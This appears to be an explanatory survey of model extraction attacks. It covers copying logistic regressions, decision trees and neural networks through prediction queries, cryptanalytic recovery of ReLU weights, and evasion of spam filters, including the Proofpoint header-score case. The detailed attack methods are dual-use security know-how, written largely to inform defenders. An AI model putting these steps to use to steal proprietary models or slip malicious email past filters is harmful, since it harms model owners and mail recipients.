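The search needs features that the attacker can adjust gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that if every feature is either present or absent, like a word in an email, even deciding whether a given feature ever affects the answer is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in all cases. Evading the classifier is easier. Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and simulated a spammer who tried to get an email through by changing as few words as possible. In 16% to 28% of runs, depending on the filter, the attack failed at the first step because swapping words between the two starting emails never revealed a feature that mattered. In the other runs, it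 found a solution within 17% of the smallest possible number of changes more than half the time. The median number of queries was about 10,000 against one filter, with 1,000 common words to choose from, and 261,000 against the other, with a dictionary of 23,000 words.

Tramèr and colleagues compared this search with a more general method, adaptive retraining. The attacker trains a copy on the labels of some random inputs, looks for new inputs that the copy classifies with the least certainty, queries those, and trains again. Unlike Lowd and Meek's search, adaptive retraining works with more than two classes. It also works when the service computes the features from raw inputs, so that the attacker cannot set them freely. The table shows the average number of queries.

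| Target model | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 2,050 by Lowd and Meek's search; 827 by retraining, for over 99% agreement |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 by retraining, for over 99.9% agreement |

Withholding the scores meant the attack needed about 50 times as many queries for models with two classes and about 100 times as many for models with several. Even so, 26,000 queries cost only 2.60 dollars at Amazon's price.

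Later methods narrowed the gap. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* used an algorithm that chooses each query to eliminate as many of the remaining candidate boundaries as possible. It needed 400 queries to extract a breast tumor classifier, whereas Lowd and Meek's search took more than 900 and located the boundary less accurately. Extracting a linear model with 64 features took 900 queries, worth nine cents.

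Decision trees are harder to copy when the service returns only labels, because the attacker then can't tell apart leaves of the same class. In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) reran path-finding without confidence values on trees they had trained with BigML. Across eight classification trees, the copies' agreement with the originals ranged from 54% of inputs, for a diabetes classifier with 126 leaves, to 95%, for a tree with nine leaves. The diabetes classifier has two classes, so 54% is little better than random guessing. Withholding confidence values gives less protection to trees that predict a number instead of a class, because the number itself can identify the leaf. The attack copied one such tree perfectly with 28,088 queries, but did not finish within the time limit on a larger one.

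*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* reports more success against trees with labels alone, using a method that concentrates its queries on inputs where nearly equally good trees disagree. The method took 244,188 queries to copy a census tree, compared with 18,323 for path-finding. The paper compares the copy's accuracy with the target's but does not report how often the two agree. Its copy of the steak tree was 73.1% accurate and the target was 52.1% accurate, so if both figures come from the same test data, the two trees disagreed on at least 21% of it.

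### Where these models are still in use

The Amazon service in these experiments has since closed to new users, and AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning* directs them to a newer product, SageMaker AI. But equation solving relies on the model's formula, so it works on any logistic regression that returns precise probabilities for inputs the attacker chooses, regardless of who hosts it. Zhao and colleagues still list it as a separate class of attack in their 2025 survey. Decision trees also remain common, and Sander and colleagues cite recent uses in medicine, credit scoring and intrusion detection.

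The owner of a linear model that returns precise probabilities should assume that any customer can make an exact copy. Copying a credit-scoring model with 30 numerical features takes 31 queries, and no practical query limit would prevent that. Returning only labels might raise the number to about 1,500, which a customer allowed 1,000 queries a day could send in two days. Removing the scores therefore gives little protection to a business that depends on keeping such a model secret, for example because fraudsters could use it to plan their payments.

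The owner of a decision tree can estimate the risk of extraction by counting the leaves whose combination of class and confidence is unique. If nearly all leaves are unique in this way, path-finding will probably recover the whole tree. Refusing incomplete inputs means the attack needs several times more queries for most trees, and withholding confidence values makes it much less accurate for large classification trees. A service that returns the nearest counterfactual reveals one of the tree's thresholds with each explanation, even if it hides the confidence. Tramèr and colleagues published their code, so owners can test equation solving and path-finding on their own models before deploying them.

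## Training a copy on the classifier's answers

Equation solving and path-finding work only on models of a particular form. An attacker can copy other classifiers, including large neural networks, by using the target model to label training data. The attacker collects inputs, sends them to the target model, records the answers, and trains a new model on these input-answer pairs by ordinary supervised learning. *Train Proxy via Replication*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND's public catalogue of attacks and countermeasures, describes this procedure.

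What the copy learns from each pair depends on the level of access. Suppose the target model gives the email from the earlier example its probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with "spam" in first place, and a half-trained copy gives it 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With score access, the attacker can compute the cross-entropy loss against all three probabilities:

$$-(0.67 \ln 0.5 + 0.24 \ln 0.3 + 0.09 \ln 0.2) = 0.90$$

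This loss reaches its minimum, 0.83, when the copy's probabilities match the target's. With label-only access, the loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$, and it keeps falling as the copy's probability for "spam" rises towards 1. Labels therefore show which class the target considers most probable for each input, but not how much more probable it is than the others.

### Where the inputs come from

According to *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, having inputs that resemble the target's training data matters more than any method of choosing queries. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues measured this effect by attacking a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 93.61% accurate. They used only the labels it returned and the same type of pretrained network for every copy. The table shows the copies' accuracy.

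| Attacker's inputs | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own training images | 82.3% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| Other photographs of the same ten classes | 71.3% | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Images made by Stable Diffusion, a public image generator | 66.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |

An attacker with 1,000 of the original training images made a better copy than one with 45,000 generated images. Few attackers have the original images, yet a third of the 44 attack papers that Oliynyk and colleagues surveyed assume the attacker has at least some of them. Only 18% tested attacks that use different images on the same subject, which are easy to collect for most image classifiers.

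Attackers can also send images unrelated to the classifier's task. The best-known attack of this kind is Knockoff Nets, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz published in 2019. It draws its queries from a large collection of photographs, and one version uses reinforcement learning to pick those that improve the copy most. A bird-species classifier returns an answer even for a picture of a kitchen. No species is correct, but the answer depends on the same parameters as the classifier's answers for birds, so it can still help train the copy.

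*Beyond Labeling Oracles* uses a small example to show when an attacker can copy a classifier by querying inputs outside the genuine range. The classifier has two features, $x$ and $y$, and separates its classes along the line $y = \alpha x$. All genuine inputs have an $x$ between 20 and 80. An attacker who queries only points with $x$ below 20 can still find $\alpha$, because the same line continues there. If the boundary follows a different line on each side of the genuine region, the attacker learns nothing about $\alpha$ from those queries. An attacker who doesn't know where the genuine region lies has to estimate five numbers instead of one, or nine if there are two extra lines on each side.

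Unrelated images produce a much more accurate copy when the classifier returns probabilities than when it returns only labels. In one study, an attacker sent 100,000 unrelated images to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.6% accuracy (Atli et al., cited in Oliynyk et al.). The copy reached 88.2% with probabilities and 53.6% with only labels. Later attacks narrowed the difference. One copy reached 83.06% using only labels for 30,000 unrelated images, while its target had 92.18% accuracy.

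In data-free extraction, the attacker has no images and trains a second network, the generator, to make them. In the version that *Beyond Labeling Oracles* tested, the generator learns to produce inputs on which the copy and the target model disagree. The attacker corrects these disagreements by training the copy on the target's answers. The generator is then trained to find new ones. This takes many queries because almost all possible inputs look like noise. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* estimates that a random image has a 0.00001% chance of falling in the region of genuine CIFAR-10 images.

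The most accurate data-free copy in Oliynyk and colleagues' comparison reached 94.02% accuracy, against 95.54% for its target. To get there, the attack needed probabilities and 20 million queries, or 400 for every image in the training set. With labels alone and 8 million queries, the same method reached 87.93%. Oliynyk and colleagues' own attack used far fewer queries because it generated images with Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on real photographs of things like cats and trucks.

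### Choosing the queries

An attacker who has more inputs than they can send as queries has to choose which ones to send. One way is active learning, in which the attacker trains a preliminary copy on a small first batch of answers and uses it to rank the remaining inputs. Tramèr and colleagues did this when they used adaptive retraining on logistic regressions.

Oliynyk and colleagues tested active learning with their generated images on three target models. With 10,000 queries, it raised the copies' accuracy by 3.6 to 4.9 percentage points compared with random selection. With 5,000 queries, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 3.3. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that with small budgets the first batch is too small to train a copy that can rank the other inputs well. Even the largest gain was less than half of what the attacker would have gained by using real photographs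 of the same classes.

Another method, adversarial augmentation, slightly alters images until the copy classifies them differently, then queries the target model with the altered versions. This tests the copy close to its decision boundary, where it is most likely to be wrong. In the same experiments, the method with 10,000 queries raised the copy's accuracy by 2.4 points for one target model and lowered it by 3.6 for another.

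### Learning from images the attacker never sends

An attacker can improve a copy using inputs that the classifier never labeled. Semi-supervised learning does this by combining a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones. In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues presented an attack that used a semi-supervised method called MixMatch, whereas earlier work on saving queries had concentrated on active learning. During training, MixMatch assigns provisional labels to the unlabeled images and learns from those as well, along with altered versions of the images.

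They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The table gives the accuracy of the copies.

| Training method | SVHN, 250 queries | SVHN, 4,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 250 queries | CIFAR-10, 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 79.25% | 94.25% | 53.35% | 86.51% |
| MixMatch | 95.82% | 97.07% | 87.98% | 93.29% |
| *Target model* | *97.36%* | *97.36%* | *95.75%* | *95.75%* |

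On both datasets, MixMatch with 250 queries did better than ordinary training with 4,000. A limit of a few hundred queries per customer would therefore not have stopped this attacker. But the attacker had all of the target's training images (73,257 for SVHN and 50,000 for CIFAR-10) and lacked only the labels. The experiments do not show how well 250 queries would work with fewer or different images.

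The same researchers also attacked a much larger model, the classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. It had 193 million parameters and chose the correct one of 1,000 classes for 84.2% of ImageNet test images. The attacker had ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, ignored their labels, and got the target model's answers for a tenth of them. To learn from the rest, the attacker also trained the copy to tell whether each image had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Nobody needs to label images for this task, but a network has to recognise shapes to do it well.

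A network trained on the public labels for a tenth of the images was right 61.2% of the time. Adding the rotation task raised this to 62.5%, and replacing the public labels with the target's answers raised it to 64.5%. The attack succeeded by the researchers' definition, which was to beat a network trained on public labels, but the copy was still about 20 percentage points less accurate than the target.

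Copies matched the original more closely when trained on its answers for all 1.3 million images. By the lenient measure based on the five highest-ranked classes, the larger of the two networks tested reached 96.24% fidelity, compared with 95.11% for the same network trained on public labels. With a tenth of the images and no rotation task, copies trained on only the five highest of the 1,000 probabilities for each image were slightly more faithful than copies trained on all of them.

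### The starting model

A copy that starts from a public pretrained network can already recognize general image features before the first query. This accounts for much of the advantage that pretrained copies had in *Attackers Can Do Better*, although those copies were also larger networks.

The attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture, so keeping it secret gives the owner little protection against this kind of attack. One of the target models was a ResNet-34, a common image network with 34 layers. With 1,000 queries, a copy based on the smaller ResNet-18 reached 82.31% accuracy, while one based on ResNet-34 reached 79.35%. With 45,000 queries, the ResNet-34 copy was more accurate, at 96.67% compared with 95.29%. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the attacker should choose the copy's size based on the amount and difficulty of the available data.

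The attacker may benefit more from knowing whether the target model started from a pretrained network. When the target was a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, a copy also trained from scratch, using 45,000 generated images, agreed with it on 68.34% of test images. Agreement was only 51.01% when the ResNet-34 was pretrained. Pretrained copies showed no similar disadvantage against targets trained from scratch. Since pretrained networks are free, an owner cannot count on the attacker training a copy from scratch.

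### Why the copy stops short of the original

Training starts from random parameters and uses the examples in a random order. Graphics processors can also round results slightly differently from one run to the next. Two networks trained on the same data therefore end up with different parameters and disagree on some inputs.

Jagielski and colleagues measured how much this limits an attacker who has the target's exact training images and settings. Their target was the clothing classifier mentioned earlier, trained on the Fashion-MNIST collection. In some runs the attacker also used the target's random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial parameters and the order of the examples. The table shows the fidelity of the copies.

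| Test inputs | Same seeds as the target | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples made against the target | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Uniformly random inputs | 65.7% | 60.2% |

Knowing the seeds made almost no difference on ordinary images. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the graphics processor. Another possible cause is that the target learned from the original labels while the copies learned from the target's answers, so their training differed even with the same seeds.

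The figure of 93.7% is not a general ceiling. The MixMatch copy of the SVHN classifier reached 97.61% fidelity with 4,000 queries. The target's own accuracy explains much of the difference, since the clothing classifier was right on only about 90% of test images. If a target model has accuracy $a$, and the copy reproduces a share $c$ of its correct answers and a share $m$ of its mistakes, then

$$\text{fidelity} = a\,c + (1-a)\,m$$

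Oliynyk and colleagues found that copies with the same architecture as the target agreed with it on 95% to 98% of the inputs it classified correctly ($c$), but on only 21% to 51% of those it got wrong ($m$). For their most accurate target model, the copy's fidelity is $0.9714 \times 0.9818 + 0.0286 \times 0.5140 = 0.968$. The target's mistakes contribute only 0.015 to this total, so the copy can fail to reproduce half of them and still have high fidelity. Many mistakes are accidents of one training run, so they are harder to copy than correct answers, which follow patterns that any good classifier of the same images would learn. Jagielski and colleagues similarly found that copies agreed with the target most reliably on typical examples of a class.

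A copy's fidelity usually doesn't exceed its target's accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues describe that accuracy as a limit, but several copies exceeded it. One of their own agreed with its target on 91.95% of test images, although the target was only 91.76% accurate, and the fidelity of the clothing classifier's copies was more than three points above that classifier's accuracy.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect some networks to resist this kind of attack. In *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019) studied networks with random weights using the statistical-query model, in which a learning algorithm can request only averages over all inputs, not individual examples. It can ask how often a certain rule agrees with the target, for example, and each average may be off by a small amount. Gradient descent fits this description because each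 step uses an average over a batch of examples.

Their proof follows two inputs through the layers of a random network in which each neuron outputs only +1 or −1. The similarity $c$ of the two inputs is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical inputs and 0 for unrelated ones. On average, one layer changes it to

$$\mu(c) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(c)$$

Applying this formula repeatedly to two inputs with a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.71 after one layer, 0.51 after two and 0.14 after five. In a deep network, even very similar inputs therefore get nearly unrelated answers. Any fixed guess at the network's function agrees with it barely more often than a coin toss, so the averages give the learner almost no information. To predict the answers noticeably better than chance, a statistical-query algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

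Das and colleagues proved this only for neurons with outputs of +1 or −1. They conjecture that it also holds for ReLU networks, and support this with experiments in which the learner knew the architecture and received 10 million labeled examples. For ReLU and the other neuron types, learning worked well on shallow random networks but did no better than chance on deep ones.

The theorem is weak evidence about deployed classifiers, although Jagielski and colleagues infer from it that most learning-based extraction inherits this inefficiency. Random networks are hard to learn because they often give similar inputs different answers, but training produces networks that usually give them the same answer. The successful copies above show that gradient descent can learn trained networks. The theorem also does not apply to attacks that measure individual answers precisely and calculate the weights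 from them.

### What an attacker saves

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* disputes the usual argument for taking extraction seriously, which is that a copy costs less than a new model. It divides the cost of a model into collecting data, labeling it and training. Extraction does not avoid the cost of training, because the attacker still has to train the copy. With 30% of the original training data, copies learned no faster from the target's answers than from the true labels.

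How much an attacker saves by taking labels from the target model depends on what labels cost elsewhere. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* quotes a commercial price at which the MixMatch attacker could have bought 250 labels from people for 10 dollars. Most of the efficiency in the MixMatch experiment came from the learning method and the 50,000 unlabeled images. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* accepts that the target model may be the cheapest source of labels for medical images.

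Querying the classifier with inputs from other sources helps attackers mainly when they have little suitable data of their own. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* gave attackers a query budget equal to the size of the CIFAR-10 training set and varied how many of the original images they had. When they had 1% of the images, filling the rest of the budget with other inputs improved the copy by up to 50%. When they had half, the improvement was at most 1.4%.

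To make answers to unrelated inputs uninformative, the researchers then modified the target model to return a plausible false answer whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Unrelated images helped attackers less, and some attackers ended up with worse copies than if they had sent only their few genuine images. The effect was weaker for a text classifier, because the attacker's made-up sentences resembled genuine ones. From these results the paper concludes that an attacker cannot reduce both the data and the queries needed, and that the practical threat is "often exaggerated". But ordinary services do not return false answers, so the experiment shows that this reduction depends on informative answers to unrelated inputs and does not rule it out.

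Oliynyk and colleagues concluded that earlier work had underestimated attackers. Using active learning and 10,000 generated images, they trained a copy to 78.51% accuracy from the target's labels alone. An earlier data-free attack had needed 20 million queries to reach 78.72%. They thought researchers had focused too much on the target's architecture and on attacks with millions of queries, and too little on good data, a suitable starting network and careful tuning of the training.

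The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* counts an attack as successful if the copy performs nearly as well as the target, so a copy that is 15 points worse fails. The image generator also supplied, for free, the kind of prior knowledge that paper considers decisive. As generators improve, more attackers will have such knowledge for everyday subjects, though probably not for proprietary records or rare medical conditions. An owner can estimate the exposure by asking how easily an outsider could get realistic inputs and how much it would cost to have people label them.

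This debate is about thieves. An attacker who wants to evade a particular filter has to query it, whatever labels cost elsewhere.

### A prediction service and a mail filter

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, simulated an attacker who knew the features and their ranges but learned only whether the classifier accepted or rejected each input. They trained three classifiers on Google's Cloud Prediction service, which did not disclose the type of model it used, and then attacked them.

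The attack starts with one accepted and one rejected input. It repeatedly takes two inputs that got opposite answers, finds the midpoint between them, moves a short random distance at right angles to the line joining them, and queries the resulting point. The queries gather near the decision boundary and spread along it. After 1,000 queries, which cost about 50 cents in total, the attacker trained a linear model on the answers and used it to generate inputs that the target should accept.

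| Classifier | Accuracy of the target | Accuracy of the copy | Attack inputs accepted by the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 93% | 48.1% | 100% |
| Network intrusions | 99% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Bots, from mouse movements | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Two of the copies were as accurate as the originals or nearly so, but the spam copy was slightly less accurate than a coin toss. This was probably because the attacker's queries covered the whole range of each feature, while most features in real emails have values near the bottom. The attacker had learned the boundary in a region that contains almost no emails.

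The acceptance rates are poor evidence that the copying worked. A simpler attack in the same study built no copy and only varied inputs the classifier had already accepted, yet it did at least as well on all three targets. The attackers could also submit any combination of feature values, whether or not a working spam message could have it. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that even a rough copy is enough for evasion, but evasion would be harder for an attacker with a particular message to deliver.

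In the second case, researchers copied part of Proofpoint's commercial email filter. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, confirms that outsiders could build a "copy-cat" classifier from scores the filter left in email headers. The entry covers versions up to 8 September 2019.

MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems, describes how the researchers copied the filter. They sent many emails through it and collected the scores from the headers. Each header contained several scores, and they chose "mlxlogscore" because it correlated with the others. It usually lay between 1 and 999, with higher values for safer messages. They then trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, ignoring word order. By testing words on the copy, they found that "calculation" and "asset" raised the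 score and that "software" and "unsub" lowered it. They used these findings to write malicious emails that received higher scores from the real filter.

Sources disagree about how serious this was. MITRE ATLAS reports that the emails bypassed the protection system. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint rated the severity as low (3.7 out of 10) and objected that the copied score was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block spam. It added that most customers also had a newer engine, which updates its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient, and that a different part of the product detects malware. These objections cast doubt on whether the copy would have defeated the whole filter for long, but they do not contradict the finding that outsiders could copy one of its components.

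Senders could obtain Proofpoint's scores, which the company had not meant to share, because some customers' mail servers returned messages for nonexistent recipients with the filter's headers still attached. Proofpoint advised customers to reject such messages at the filter, before they reach a server that might return them. Customers could also remove the score header, which the company says does not affect how well the filter works.

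## Recovering a neural network's weights from its scores

A trained copy of a neural network disagrees with the original on some inputs, even if the attacker has the original training data. Direct recovery avoids this limit by calculating the weights from the network's scores, much as equation solving does for logistic regression. It uses the bends in a ReLU network's output. These bends occur at critical points, where a neuron switches on or off, and they depend on that neuron's weights.

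A method by Milli and colleagues needed the service to return gradients with its predictions. Jagielski and colleagues later developed the first practical attack on networks with one hidden layer that uses only the logits.

### One hidden layer in four steps

Suppose the target network has two input features and one hidden neuron:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 + \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 4x_2 - 3)$$

The attacker knows the general form but none of the numbers, and starts by looking for a critical point along a line. Keeping $x_2$ at 0 and varying $x_1 = t$ gives $f(t) = 1 + \text{ReLU}(2t - 3)$. The network returns 1 at $t = 0$ and 6 at $t = 4$. One more query close to each of these points shows that the slopes there are 0 and 2. The left line is therefore $y = 1$, and the right one is $y = 6 + 2(t - 4)$. They meet at $t = 1.5$, where the neuron switches.

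A fifth query checks the result. The two lines predict an output of 1 at $t = 1.5$, and the network returns 1. If a second neuron had added $\text{ReLU}(t - 3)$, the lines would have met at $t = 2$ with a predicted output of 1, but the network would have returned 2. The attacker would then know that the interval contained more than one bend and would search each half separately. Once an interval contains only one bend, this method finds it in a handful of queries, whereas binary search takes about 20 halvings to locate it to within a millionth of the interval. In a network with one hidden layer, every neuron switches exactly once along a sufficiently long line, unless the line runs parallel to the boundary where that neuron switches. One long line can therefore reveal a critical point for every neuron.

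Next, the attacker compares the slopes on either side of the critical point $x = (1.5, 0)$. For a direction $\Delta$ and a small step $\varepsilon$, the change in slope is

$$\frac{f(x + \varepsilon\Delta) - 2f(x) + f(x - \varepsilon\Delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Any neuron that does not switch at $x$ contributes equal and opposite amounts on the two sides, so only the switching neuron affects the result. Here the slope changes by 2 along the first feature and by 4 along the second, so the second weight is twice the first in magnitude. Moving both features together changes the slope by 2 instead of 2 + 4 = 6, so the weights have opposite signs. The attacker sets them to 1 and −2. Since the neuron's input is zero at (1.5, 0), the bias must be −1.5. All three values are half the true ones, but the outgoing weight can compensate.

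The attacker must still determine the neuron's overall sign. The values −1, 2 and 1.5 would produce the same bend, but the neuron would be active on the opposite side of it. With the recovered values, the neuron's input is 1 at (2.5, 0) and −1 at (0.5, 0). The network returns 3 at the first point and 1 at both the second point and the critical point. Since the output differs only at (2.5, 0), the neuron is active there and the chosen sign is right. With many hidden neurons, the attacker solves linear equations to find a move that changes only one neuron's input. This version of the attack therefore requires fewer hidden neurons than input features.

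Only the last layer's weights are still unknown. The attacker can now compute the hidden neuron's output for any input, and the network's output is a linear function of it. The attacker can therefore find the remaining weights by least squares, which picks the values with the smallest total squared error. In the example, the copy's neuron outputs 1 at (2.5, 0) and 0 at (0.5, 0), where the network returned 3 and 1, so the outgoing weight is 2 and the constant is 1. The copy, $1 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2 - 1.5)$, is the same function as the target. This step needs no new queries because the answers from the earlier steps supply enough equations.

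### Results and a repair by training

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on networks they had trained on MNIST digits. They later added a repair step. The table shows the copies' fidelity with and without this step, where they reported it.

| Parameters | Queries | Direct recovery | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 150,000 | 100% | |
| 50,000 | 600,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 1.2 million ($2^{20.2}$) | 99.98% | 100% |
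| 200,000 | 2.4 million | | 99.95% |
| 400,000 | 4.8 million | | 99.31% |

A fidelity of 99.98% means that the copy and the target disagreed on two of the 10,000 test images. The attack takes about 12 queries per parameter, whatever the network's task. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave the same results as MNIST networks of equal size, although classifying photographs is much harder than classifying digits. The attack on the Instagram classifier used about as many queries as this attack needed for the smallest network in the table, but produced only a rough copy of a far larger model.

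The errors arose because about one slope measurement in 10,000 gave a badly wrong weight. One wrong weight matters little by itself, but the attacker calculates the neuron's bias from its weights, and a wrong bias affects every input. The hybrid method repairs this by keeping the recovered first-layer weights fixed and using gradient descent to learn the last layer's weights and a correction to the biases. Training alone could not reach an exact copy because it would have too many free parameters, but here direct recovery has already determined most of them. In the worst case reported, evidently not one of the runs behind the 99.98% average, the repair raised the fidelity of a copy with 128 hidden neurons from 80% to 99.75%. Every adversarial example made with the repaired copies also fooled the target.

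### What deeper networks add

In a network with several hidden layers, a bend in the output can come from a neuron in any of them, and the attacker cannot tell which layer from the bend alone. The attacker also controls the inputs of deeper neurons only indirectly, because these inputs are the outputs of other neurons. The attacker uses each recovered layer to work out the next, so small errors grow from layer to layer.

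*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) addressed all three problems with ideas from cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption. A block cipher encrypts data in repeated rounds that depend on a secret key, just as a network processes an input in layers that depend on its weights. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and studies how the results differ. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand attackers who can choose the messages. Carlini and colleagues argue that it would be very surprising if neural networks withstood such attackers, since engineers design them to be accurate rather than to resist attack.

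The attack recovers one layer at a time. It collects many critical points and treats each as if it belonged to the first layer. Two critical points of the same first-layer neuron give the same weights up to scale, while points from deeper layers seem to give unrelated results, so the attacker keeps the weights that turn up more than once. The attacker can then calculate the first layer's output for any input and attack the remaining layers as a smaller network.

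For a deeper neuron, the attacker makes small random changes to the input, uses the recovered layers to calculate how each change alters the neuron's inputs, and solves linear equations for its weights. But at any one input, about half of the neurons in the previous layer output zero, so each critical point reveals only the weights attached to the others. Suppose one point gives the weights (2, 4, ?, 6, ?) and another gives (3, 6, ?, ?, 15). The first two weights have the same ratio in both, so the points probably belong to the same neuron. Multiplying the second set by 2/3 and merging it with the first gives (2, 4, ?, 6, 10). To find the missing weight, the attacker follows the neuron's critical points to a region where the third neuron of the previous layer is active.

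The weights initially recovered for the first layer have errors of about one in a million. These errors grow to about one in 10,000 in the second layer, which can make the third layer impossible to recover. Carlini and colleagues refine each layer before recovering the next. They use the recovered weights to predict new critical points, measure where these points are, and solve for the weights again. This reduces the relative error from about $2^{-15}$ to $2^{-35}$.

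The method copied a digit-recognition network with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's outputs differed from the target's by at most $2^{-25}$, or about 0.00000003. The earlier attack, on a network of the same shape, left output errors of up to about 34. But this network had only one hidden layer, and the deepest network the method copied had three hidden layers and 1,110 parameters.

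### From the signs to a complete deep network

The signs were the main obstacle to copying larger networks. An attacker can still find them by changing one neuron's input at a time and watching the output if the layers shrink quickly enough. When they didn't, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer and test whether the critical points of the next layer fitted. The number of combinations grows from 1,024 for a layer of 10 neurons to about $10^{77}$ for a layer of 256.

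Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues removed this exhaustive search in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), which appeared at the cryptography conference Eurocrypt in 2024. "Polynomial time" means the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each extra neuron. Their main technique, the neuron wiggle, starts at a critical point of a neuron and moves the input in the direction that changes that neuron most, then in the opposite direction. The ReLU blocks the neuron's change on one side and passes it on the other, so the larger change in output usually marks the active side.

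Other neurons also change the output and can mislead the attacker, who picks the side where the output moves more. If the neuron changes the output by 3 and the others together change it by −1, the output moves by 2 on the active side and 1 on the inactive side, so the attacker chooses correctly. If the others change it by −2, the output moves by 1 on the active side and 2 on the inactive side, so the attacker chooses wrongly. The attack therefore repeats the test at 200 critical points per neuron and takes the majority result. For the first two layers and the last hidden layer, Canales-Martínez and colleagues solve systems of linear equations that give all the signs in a layer at once.

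They tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters, and found the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. They assumed that the attacker already knew every weight up to its sign, so the extraction was incomplete. Foerster and colleagues later found that recovering the weights up to sign was harder than finding the signs. They attacked a digit-recognition network with eight layers of 16 neurons and gave up on the fourth layer after 36 hours, having recovered 6 of its 16 neurons.

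Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, explained why the attack got stuck and presented the first complete polynomial-time extraction of deep trained networks at Eurocrypt 2026. One cause was a shortage of independent equations. Suppose that at some input only two neurons are active in the first layer and three in the second. However the attacker changes the input, the second layer's outputs can vary in only two independent ways. This is too few to determine the three weights connecting them to a neuron in the third layer, so a range of solutions remains. Another critical point of the same neuron gives a different range, and the true weights must lie in both. In the fourth layer of one network, the original method had a unique solution at only about 6% of the critical points. Combining points in pairs made at least 90% of them usable.

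The other cause was Carlini and colleagues' mistaken assumption that critical points from deeper layers would give unrelated results. Two such points give consistent results if the same neurons are active in all the layers in between, because those layers then act as one fixed linear function. As a result, the attacker mistakes the deeper neuron for one in the current layer. Liu and colleagues detect many of these cases by checking where a neuron's critical points bend. These points form a flat surface that bends only where it meets a critical point of an earlier neuron. If the surface bends where no recovered neuron switches, the neuron lies deeper in the network. They also combine the two ways of finding signs, using the neuron wiggle where it is most reliable and solving equations for the rest.

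The table shows their two completed extractions. Both targets had eight hidden layers of eight neurons.

| | Digit network | Photograph network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 6,800 | about 25,000 |
| Queries | about 300 million | about 930 million |
| Time | 1 hour 47 minutes | 19 hours 31 minutes |
| Share of relevant weights recovered | 99.68% | 99.90% |
| Share of inputs that use no missing weight | 74.8% | 73.5% |

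The share of weights recovered overstates the quality of the copies, because more than 90% of the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In the last four hidden layers of the digit network, the attack found between 85% and 93% of the weights. A few missing weights affected about a quarter of the inputs. On the rest, the copies' outputs were within 0.04% of the correct values. The inputs were random, with features between −1,000 and 1,000, so these results do not show how often the copies would agree with the targets on real images.

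Some of the missing weights would remain unrecovered even with more queries. A neuron may be inactive at every critical point of a neuron in the next layer, so the weight between them never affects the measurements. That weight can still affect the output at other inputs, where both neurons are active. In the digit network, one such weight affected 11% of inputs. A third attack, on a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, stopped at the seventh layer because the recovered values were too imprecise.

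Deeper networks also took far more queries to copy. The digit network took about 44,000 queries per parameter, compared with 12 for networks with one hidden layer. At Amazon's old price of $0.0001 per prediction, copying it would have cost about $30,000, although anyone could train a similar network on free data.

Owners who want to keep returning scores have few reliable ways to make the weights harder to recover. TraintoDefend is a defence against this family of attacks, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presents an attack that defeats it. The attack regroups its partial results as it collects more critical points.

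### Other activation functions and convolutional networks

All these attacks depend on critical points, the places where the network's function bends. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that their method extends to any activation function made of straight pieces, such as the leaky ReLU, which lets a small fraction of negative inputs through. It does not extend to smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which have no critical points. Later researchers adapted the approach to the PReLU, a leaky ReLU whose slope for negative inputs is itself a trained parameter, and to other activation functions. A smooth function does not guarantee that the weights stay hidden. Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that the outputs of a sigmoid network determine its architecture and weights, apart from changes that leave the function the same, although his proof does not provide a practical attack.

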